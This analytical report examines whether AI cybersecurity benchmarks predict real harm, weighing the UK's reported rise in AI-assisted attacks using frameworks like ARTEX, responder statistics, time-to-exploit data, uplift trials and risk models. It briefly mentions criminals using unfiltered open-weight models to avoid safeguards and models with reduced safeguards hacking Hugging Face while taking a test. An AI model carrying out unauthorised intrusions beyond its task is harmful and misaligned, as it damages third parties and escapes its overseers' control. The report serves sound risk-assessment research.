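| Attackers using AI frameworks | Many unrelated old weaknesses, rapid attempts at all of them, and traces of tools like ARTEX |

### The UK's "marked rise"

In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on 24 November, three officials of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), including an incident handler and a data scientist, wrote that they had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. They based this on reports from organisations in several sectors of incidents involving attack frameworks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the officials named ARTEX as the main framework and also listed Cairn, PentAGI, RedAmon, Xalgorix and Darkmoon.

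So the centre did judge whether attacks used AI, and it probably had stronger evidence than fluent emails, because frameworks like these are noisy and leave recognisable traces. But the number of attacks labelled this way can also rise because responders get better at recognising them. Few responders would have known what an ARTEX intrusion looked like in August, and many more would have known by November. Victims will also report more attacks if an AI framework sets off alarms that a careful human intruder would not, even if the number of break-ins stays the same. Neither Johnson nor Martin gives a count from the centre, so outsiders can't check how marked the rise was.

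Earlier statements were more cautious. On 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but attacks had not risen comparably. On 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts still hadn't seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being found. Three weeks later, the centre said the rise in AI-assisted attacks had begun in September.

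Reporting delays may be the whole explanation. But both statements could also be true, because existing attackers may have switched to AI tools. In a made-up example, if a country had 1,000 attacks every month and the share using AI rose from 5% to 20%, AI-assisted attacks would quadruple from 50 to 200. The country would be no worse off unless the attacks also became more damaging. The officials' description is consistent with this. They wrote that the weaknesses were old and that the tools gave a typical attacker "no new capability", but also that the frameworks provided "an uplift in capability" through speed, thoroughness and low cost.

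### What responders saw

The security industry calls October 2026 "Black October". Reuters asked 16 incident response, technology and insurance firms about it, and most reported a sharp increase in breaches, with many of the increases between 30% and 100%. Cisco's incidents were more than double its 2026 average. Compared with October 2025, incidents rose 72% at Kroll, 60% at LevelBlue and 27% at Booz Allen Hamilton. Sygnia, an Israeli company, turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had in the first half of the year.

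These figures cover several countries, so Japanese suppliers and Japanese publicity can't explain them. But a comparison with the previous October can't show when the increase happened, and Rapid7, which reported a 41% increase, described a climb that had lasted all year. Some firms counted requests for help, which tripled at the cloud security company Wiz. When responders are full, though, one victim may call several firms and be counted more than once.

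In the survey, Sophos and Huntress had the same number of incidents as a year earlier, although Sophos billed 23% more hours. Rapid7's increase was all in lower-level intrusions, while the number of severe ones stayed level. Its vice president Christiaan Beek was wary of claims that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders. If Rapid7's clients are typical, a large rise in attacks came with little or no rise in the worst outcomes, at least so far. That pattern could come from beginners running frameworks against easy targets, or from better detection of minor break-ins, which need not involve AI.

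### Time-to-exploit

If AI makes attackers faster, the effect might appear in the speed of attacks before it appears in their number. The usual measure of speed is time-to-exploit, the average number of days between the release of a patch for a flaw and the first known attack that uses the flaw. A negative number means that, on average, the first attack came before the patch. Mandiant's figure fell from 63 days for 2018–19 to 32 for 2021–22, 5 for 2023 and minus 1 for 2024, and its *M-Trends 2026* report estimated minus 7 for 2025.

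The fall from 63 days to 32 was almost complete before ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so it is poor evidence of an effect from AI. The 2023 average of 5 days depends heavily on the method, because Mandiant left out 15 outliers. With them, the average would have been 47 days.

The average also mixes attacks that came before a patch with attacks that came after it. If attackers used two flaws 60 days before the patch and three others 20 days after it, the average is minus 12 days, which isn't close to any of the five. The average also falls if investigators get better at discovering attacks that went unnoticed for months, even if attackers are no faster.

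VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, measures the share of known exploited flaws that attackers had used on or before the day the flaw was published. Outliers can't distort this share, which rose from about 24% in 2024 to about 29% in 2025. The increase is modest, and it too depends on how quickly somebody notices the first attack.

Both series stop at the end of 2025, before ARTEX, and they may be poor measures for 2026 anyway, because defenders now use AI to find flaws too. Richard Horne, who heads the UK centre, said in November that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. When a company patches a flaw before attackers exploit it, any later attack counts as a positive number of days, so time-to-exploit could get longer even while attackers get faster.

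A more basic problem is that time-to-exploit records only the first attack on each flaw. According to the UK officials, the frameworks exploit known weaknesses, such as a forgotten key or an unprotected connection between programs. Many of these have no patch date, and the others were first attacked long ago, so thousands of extra break-ins through them would not change time-to-exploit. AI may instead have changed the time spent on each victim. Loui said that in one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the intruder gave the agent only rudimentary instructions, and after 90 minutes it had found and exploited a flaw. Nobody seems to publish the average time per victim for attacks with and without AI.

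### How much the timing proves

The *International AI Safety Report* came out in February 2026, before the autumn figures, but its warning that a trend might come from AI or from something unrelated applies to them too. The warning matters less for a sudden rise than for a slow one. Many things could have made attacks more common over five years, but a cause that multiplied reports in Japan within weeks and doubled Cisco's caseload in the same month has to be new, fast and international.

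The best argument for reading something into the timing is that each rival explanation covers only part of the evidence. A bad week at a Japanese hosting company can't explain an Israeli responder's workload, and the PHP flaw came too late to explain the Japanese count. A free attack framework that spread between August and October fits both the dates and the geography, and UK officials found such frameworks in incidents. The UK finding matters most, because the trend and the case evidence have different weaknesses. Better labelling can't explain the 830 reports, because that table has no label for AI, and publicity in Japan can't explain why ARTEX was on a British victim's network.

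Global publicity about "Black October" is also new, fast and international, so it could explain some of what the framework explains. The timing also fits ARTEX only loosely. Reports in Japan were already rising in the spring, and most of the ARTEX consoles that ThreatRoundup counted first appeared after 8 October, when the surge in Japan had already begun. Attackers may have hidden their consoles better early on, or used other frameworks, but both are guesses.

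AI tools probably added to the number of attacks in autumn 2026, but it isn't possible to tell how much, because no published figure for October comes with a comparison group. Japan could supply one when the commission publishes its totals for October to December. These should appear around March 2027, since the totals for April to June came out at the start of September. If reports of lost documents and misaddressed letters also jumped in October, companies were reporting more of everything. If those reports stayed flat, the case for a real surge in hacking would be stronger but not conclusive, because the publicity was about hackers and might have led companies to look only for hacking.

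## Has any benchmark been shown to predict harm?

Testing whether a benchmark predicts harm requires the scores of several models and the results of real attacks that used each one. No published study seems to have both. Japan's October surge wouldn't provide a test even if AI were proven to have caused it, because the surge mixes many attackers using many models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which estimates uplift from Cybench and BountyBench scores, says there is "no objectively verifiable data" linking the scores to uplift. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) collected more than 50,000 sources on AI and software flaws and found none that attributed a measurable share of break-ins to AI agents.

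### Project Glasswing

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, came closest to such a test, but studied defenders instead of attackers. In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a group of large US organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working exploits in a controlled environment. The best public models at the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored 40.7 and 38.1. Mosk ran a difference-in-differences study with firms in China and Russia as the comparison group, because they could not get Mythos Preview.

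Compared with the Chinese technology firms, the firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they published, adding about 36 per firm per month. They published about 150% more high-impact flaws and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change.

Mosk also reports that the share of these firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%. The share could have fallen because the firms published more flaws, even if attackers exploited just as many. For example, with invented numbers, if attackers exploit 14 of 1,000 published flaws, the share is 1.4%. If the firms then publish 2,800 flaws and attackers still exploit 14, the share falls to 0.5%.

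A higher ExploitBench score went with more flaws found in real software, which is some evidence that the benchmark predicts bug-finding outside the test. But one gap in scores can't show whether ten more points would bring more discoveries. Anthropic chose the firms and promised up to $100 million in free usage, which may account for part of the increase. As for harm, the attackers in the study had no access to Mythos Preview, and nobody recorded which models they did use.

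Outside bug hunters also reacted to the programme. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. Attackers might change targets in a similar way, and a model's score doesn't indicate whether they would.

### From a score to a sum of money

Some researchers build risk models instead of waiting for outcome data. *Toward Quantitative Modeling* estimates the yearly loss from a type of attack by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the share of attempts that succeed, and the damage each success does. It covers nine scenarios, with attackers ranging from state spies to amateurs who send phishing emails.

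Suppose that 50 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 4% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The yearly loss is $8 million. If AI raises the number of groups to 60, the attempts per group to 25 and the success rate to 5%, the loss is $15 million. None of the three numbers rose by more than 25%, but the loss nearly doubled. Errors multiply in the same way, so an analyst who sets each of the three numbers 20% too high will overestimate the loss by 73%.

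| Step | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|
| Losses without AI | Public figures from police, government agencies, security companies and the press, which one expert per scenario reviewed |
| The AI's ability | Measured, as the hardest Cybench or BountyBench task that the model can solve |
| Effect of that ability on each factor | Judged by nine experts for one scenario and by a language model for the other eight |
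| Total loss with AI | Calculated by drawing values at random from the estimated ranges, many times over |

Outcome data would belong in the third row. For the scenario of ransomware attacks on small businesses, the researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert saw five benchmark tasks in order of difficulty and the figures for a world without AI. They then estimated what each figure would become if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Ten factors and five tasks could mean 50 estimates, each with a range. The experts discussed their answers and then estimated again, a procedure known as a Delphi study.

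The experts seem to have found these estimates hard to make. One gave a figure that was a third of the baseline for attackers without AI. Another gave the same estimates for every level of difficulty. The experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers, and disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. So the score was least informative at the high levels of ability that worry governments most.

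For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented experts, and one human expert checked for implausible answers. In the one scenario that both the model and human experts estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimates of the increase in total losses were sometimes more than ten times as high as the model's. Even close agreement would have been weak evidence that the estimates were accurate, since the model may have been trained on the same reports the experts had read, and both may have picked up the same mistakes.

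With the best models of October 2025, the estimated loss rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose most for amateur phishing, which is odd, because neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests phishing. The language model's output attributed the increase to AI's ability to write personalised emails and gather information about targets. That is reasonable, but it is general knowledge about AI and doesn't depend on the benchmark results.

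In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI seemed to reduce the losses. The researchers give two reasons. The language model predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and it often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, leaving out the rare, very expensive attacks and so lowering the average. The second reason is a product of the method, so it isn't evidence about how AI affects spies or ransomware gangs.

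The paper advises against using its exact numbers for decisions. Its more modest aim is to let experts see where they disagree. That seems achievable, since two people arguing about whether a model is "dangerous" can find out that one expects 60 groups and the other 600.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a January 2026 proposal from the University of California, Berkeley, uses a Bayesian network, as *Toward Quantitative Modeling* does. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables in which the probability of each depends on those that feed into it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling* feeds benchmark scores into its network and produces a dollar figure. The Berkeley proposal would also feed in other kinds of evaluation and information about attackers, and would revise the probabilities as evidence arrives. Its worked example is phishing, and it considers how defenders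 use AI against phishing, whereas the other model leaves out defenders' reactions. The Berkeley proposal does not set a single threshold.

Revising the probabilities is a good idea, but ambiguous outcome data would change them very little. Suppose analysts think there is a 50% chance that a new model helps phishers substantially. If it does, they put the chance that phishing losses will rise next quarter at 60%. If it doesn't, they put it at 50%, because losses rise for many reasons. If losses then rise, the analysts should raise their estimate that the model helps substantially from 50% to about 55%.

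### Flaws that no model could look up

*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, from October 2026, uses flaws that had no published description or fix, to keep the answers out of the models' training data. The researchers built five software environments. Four contained real flaws they had investigated, including some they had reported privately that were still unpatched, and the fifth was a protocol variant they constructed. Seven AI systems tried to write an exploit for each flaw and, separately, to repair it. Programs with fixed rules, not language models, graded the attempts from 0 to 1.

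| Environment | Average attack score | Average repair score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.324 | 0.379 |
| C | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| D0 | 0.333 | 0.000 |
| D1 | 0.603 | 0.083 |

Systems scored higher on repair in two environments and on attack in three. The two tasks are graded differently, so a 0.3 for attack isn't equivalent to a 0.3 for repair. On 209 publicly known flaws, where the systems could have seen the answers, GPT-5.5 exploited 201 and repaired 178, while the older GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 161 and repaired 175. The newer model was much better at attacking but hardly better at repairing, so testing only one skill would give a misleading picture of the change.

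The "subsequent attacks" in the title took place in the laboratory, where an AI agent attacked software that another agent had just tried to repair, so they are not outcome data. The attacker won 115 of 117 rounds, but a win could mean either that an exploit worked or that the repair had broken the program. The researchers reviewed only five rounds closely enough to check the state of the patch. In a separate analysis of 524 test intervals in which a defender had stopped the original exploit, another exploit still worked in 92, or about 18%.

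The study improves on public benchmarks in one respect, because no agent could look up a solution to the nonpublic flaws. But it involved no criminals or victims, and its five environments came from the researchers' own areas of expertise, so it can't show whether the scores predict harm.

### What wrong labels do to a test

Suppose a researcher had outcome data and sorted real attacks by whether investigators thought AI was involved. In the earlier example of 1,000 intrusions, investigators were right about 57% of the intrusions they flagged as involving AI and 95.5% of those they didn't flag. Assume that attackers steal data in 50% of intrusions when they use AI and 30% when they don't, a true gap of 20 percentage points.

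The 105 flagged intrusions include 60 that used AI and 45 that didn't, so attackers stole data in 30 + 13.5 = 43.5 of them, or 41.4%. The 895 unflagged intrusions include 40 that used AI and 855 that didn't, so attackers stole data in 20 + 256.5 = 276.5 of them, or 30.9%. The researcher would see a gap of 10.5 points, about half the true gap.

The general rule is:

observed gap = true gap × (share of flags that are right + share of non-flags that are right − 1)

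Here the measured gap is 20 × (0.571 + 0.955 − 1), or about 10.5. If the flags were no better than chance, the two shares would add up to 1 and the measured gap would disappear. A smaller gap is also harder to tell from luck, so the researcher would need about 3.6 times as many intrusions as with perfect labels to detect it equally well.

The rule assumes that the errors are unrelated to the outcomes, so that an AI attack that investigators miss is as likely to have ended in theft as one they catch. If more capable models leave fewer traces, that assumption fails and the result could be wrong in either direction.

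Suppose attackers use an older model in 100 attacks, which cost the victims $100,000 each, and a newer model with a higher benchmark score in another 100. Of the newer model's attacks, 50 are clumsy and cost $100,000 each, and 50 are clean and cost $300,000 each, so the average is $200,000. If investigators recognise only the clumsy ones as AI attacks, the newer model will appear to do no more damage per attack than the older one, and the benchmark will look useless. But victims with the largest losses may pay for the most thorough investigations. If only those investigations find traces of the newer model, its average will appear to be $300,000, triple the older model's, when it is really double.

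The group labeled as using no AI also includes attacks whose AI use was missed. If those attacks are the most expensive, attacks with AI could look less harmful than attacks without it.

### Too few models, and the wrong ones

Even if every published incident were correctly labeled for AI use, most would still not name the model. If they all did, there would be few models to compare. With five models, the correlation between score and harm has to exceed about 0.88 to pass the usual 5% test for statistical significance. Two unrelated quantities that both rise every year can easily pass this test. Scores have risen with most new models, while the number of companies online and journalists' attention to hacking have also grown.

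Benchmarks also become too easy for new models before there are enough outcomes to test them against. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024, and by late 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved more than half. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a draft from a company that tests models, describes existing hacking benchmarks as gradually becoming saturated, with "diminishing insight into real-world risk". Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported in July that industry was already redesigning its tests and that US agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified benchmarking process. New tests are needed, but each one starts a new series of scores, and outsiders won't be able to compare classified scores with anything.

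A model's score on a benchmark also depends on how testers run it. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examines how testers' choices affect the scores of 10 models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks, which mostly cover knowledge and analysis. Even the set of questions can vary widely. SecBench, one of the eight, reportedly has 47,910 questions, but its makers released only 3,000, and the study could use only the 661 multiple-choice questions in English. If two teams score the same model differently, one score must be a worse forecast of harm than the other.

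Meanwhile, attackers get better at using the models they have. Someone who spent 2025 learning to direct a coding agent and then downloaded ARTEX may do far more damage in 2026, even with a model whose benchmark score hasn't changed. Researchers testing whether the benchmark predicts harm would wrongly attribute the extra harm to the model if they ignored this.

Safeguards cause a different mismatch, because testers often want to know what a model can do without its safety filters, while a criminal using the public version has to get past them. Criminals can also choose an open-weight model with no filters. According to Lbath and colleagues, Anthropic found that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 developed complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. GLM 5.3 was released four months after Mythos Preview went to selected partners. So the score that matters for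 harm may be that of a later open-weight model that wasn't causing concern when Mythos Preview appeared.

### Trials with and without AI

Controlled trials avoid the labelling problem, because the researchers decide who gets AI. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned the research organisation RAND to run one between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people, half of them with chatbots that included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, tried three complete practice attacks. Differences in completion between the two groups were generally not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI.

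On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for technical people. A statistically insignificant result doesn't rule out that AI helped, since chance alone could have produced a gap of about 20 points if there had been 40 novices in each group. Safeguards also hindered the participants with AI. Half of them had a request refused, and 40% of those refused had to follow up at least three times.

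Four weeks after publishing the trial, RAND published a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, and it solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. They used simple prompts with no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

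Anyone who had used the trial to forecast what novices could do in mid-2026 would have been badly wrong. However, no novices took part in the follow-up study. RAND's staff ran the agent and inferred that anyone able to install it could do the same. That is probably true of these challenges, which had no defenders. But a real company might notice the intruder and shut the account, so a forecast of harm also has to estimate accurately how often that happens.

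A similar trial in biology, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work for eight weeks with or without AI. The researchers chose the models for their scores on relevant biology benchmarks, but found a gap between those scores and what people achieved in the laboratory. The trial is a useful precedent for testing a benchmark because it covers the score, the user and the result in one experiment.

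Other comparisons are more realistic but less controlled. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2026) tested ten professionals and seven AI agent systems on a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. The results can show whether agents that do well on puzzles also do well on ordinary, badly documented computers. But seven systems are too few to establish more than a rough match between the puzzle and network rankings, and the university had agreed to the test, so it was not a real attack.

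Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a 72-hour contest in which 120 teams with AI agents completed challenges at a significantly higher rate than 958 teams without. The teams were not assigned at random, and people who had already built a working agent may have been keener or more skilled than the average entrant. The challenges were also much like those in a benchmark.

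### Bugs whose finders name the AI

People who find software flaws, unlike criminals, have reasons to say they used AI. They may get credit for the discovery, and a company that sells the tool gets publicity. Public records of these flaws often name the finder. Lbath and colleagues counted 2,290 records from the first ten months of 2026 that named an AI system, up from 268 in all of 2025.

Some of the failures are visible too. On HackerOne, a site that runs bug bounty programmes, the AI system XBOW had 886 closed reports, and the companies that received them judged 72% to be genuine. By May 2026, independent firms had confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings they assessed from Mythos Preview. With figures like these for a dozen models, a researcher could test whether benchmark scores predict the share of reports that are confirmed, or the number of serious flaws found per dollar. Lbath and colleagues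 map what AI systems have achieved and compare it with a decade of public records, but they don't run this test.

The labels can miss AI use because people don't always mention it. Only 2.4–2.8% of the records in each quarter of 2026 name an AI system, while the total number of records for January to October rose from 39,638 in 2025 to 89,749 in 2026. AI almost certainly contributed to more of that rise than the labels show, but how much more is unknown.

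Finding and reporting a flaw is not itself a harm, and may prevent one. Lbath and colleagues looked at flaws that CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of publication. The median delay before listing was between two and five days in every year from 2022 to 2026, with no sign of shortening. Public exploit code appeared a median of five days after publication in 2026, later than in any year from 2020 to 2025. Models got much better at finding flaws and the number of published flaws more than doubled, but attacks did not come sooner after publication.

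Lbath and colleagues suggest that defenders may have kept pace with the extra flaws, or that attackers weren't yet using such systems at scale or in ways that the lists capture. Also, the 2026 figure for exploited flaws covers only those published up to mid-July, before ARTEX spread and before the rise in attacks that responders reported in the autumn.

### Warnings without validation

Supporters of benchmarks can point to a real attack in July 2026. Epoch AI's *openai accidentally hacked hugging face* argues that several independent benchmarks, including ExploitBench and the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks, had led experts to expect that leading models without safeguards could carry out an attack like it, though the exact details would have been hard to predict.

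This is a fair point about ability, and it comes from a case where the attacking models are known for certain. But Epoch AI made the argument after the event. To judge how good the warning was, we would need to collect all the warnings that the same scores had supported, including those after which no harm followed. The incident is also unusually favourable to benchmarks, because models with reduced safeguards did the hacking themselves while taking a test, whereas criminals have to find victims, get past defenders and turn the access into money.

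By the time enough attacks had accumulated to validate a benchmark, the victims would already have been harmed and the models in the study would be out of date. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) call measuring offensive ability an essential first step for defenders. They also argue that a low success rate is not very reassuring, since an agent that fails 99 times in 100 may still make money if each attempt costs almost nothing. On that view, a benchmark score needs only to show that an attack has become possible and cheap. Yet they acknowledge that current benchmarks omit critical steps, such as chaining several exploits together and controlling machines after a break-in.

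In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue against relying on scores, because risk also depends on whether attackers adopt a model and how much damage they could do with it. In their case study, leading models agreed to most requests for hacking help and answered with moderate accuracy. Lukošiūtė and Swanda still judged the risk from this use to be only moderate, because the help gave attackers limited practical advantages. Swanda later worked on *Toward Quantitative Modeling*, which adds the number of attackers and the damage per attack, but both had to come from expert judgement.

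The two positions differ more on what a high score should trigger than on whether to run the tests. Extra monitoring does little harm if the warning turns out to be false. Withholding a model does more, and the Glasswing study gives an idea of how much. Firms with access to Mythos Preview found more than twice as many flaws in their own software, while outside bug hunters and firms elsewhere had to go without it. Withholding the model prevents the harm that criminals would have done with it in the meantime, but nobody has measured that harm.
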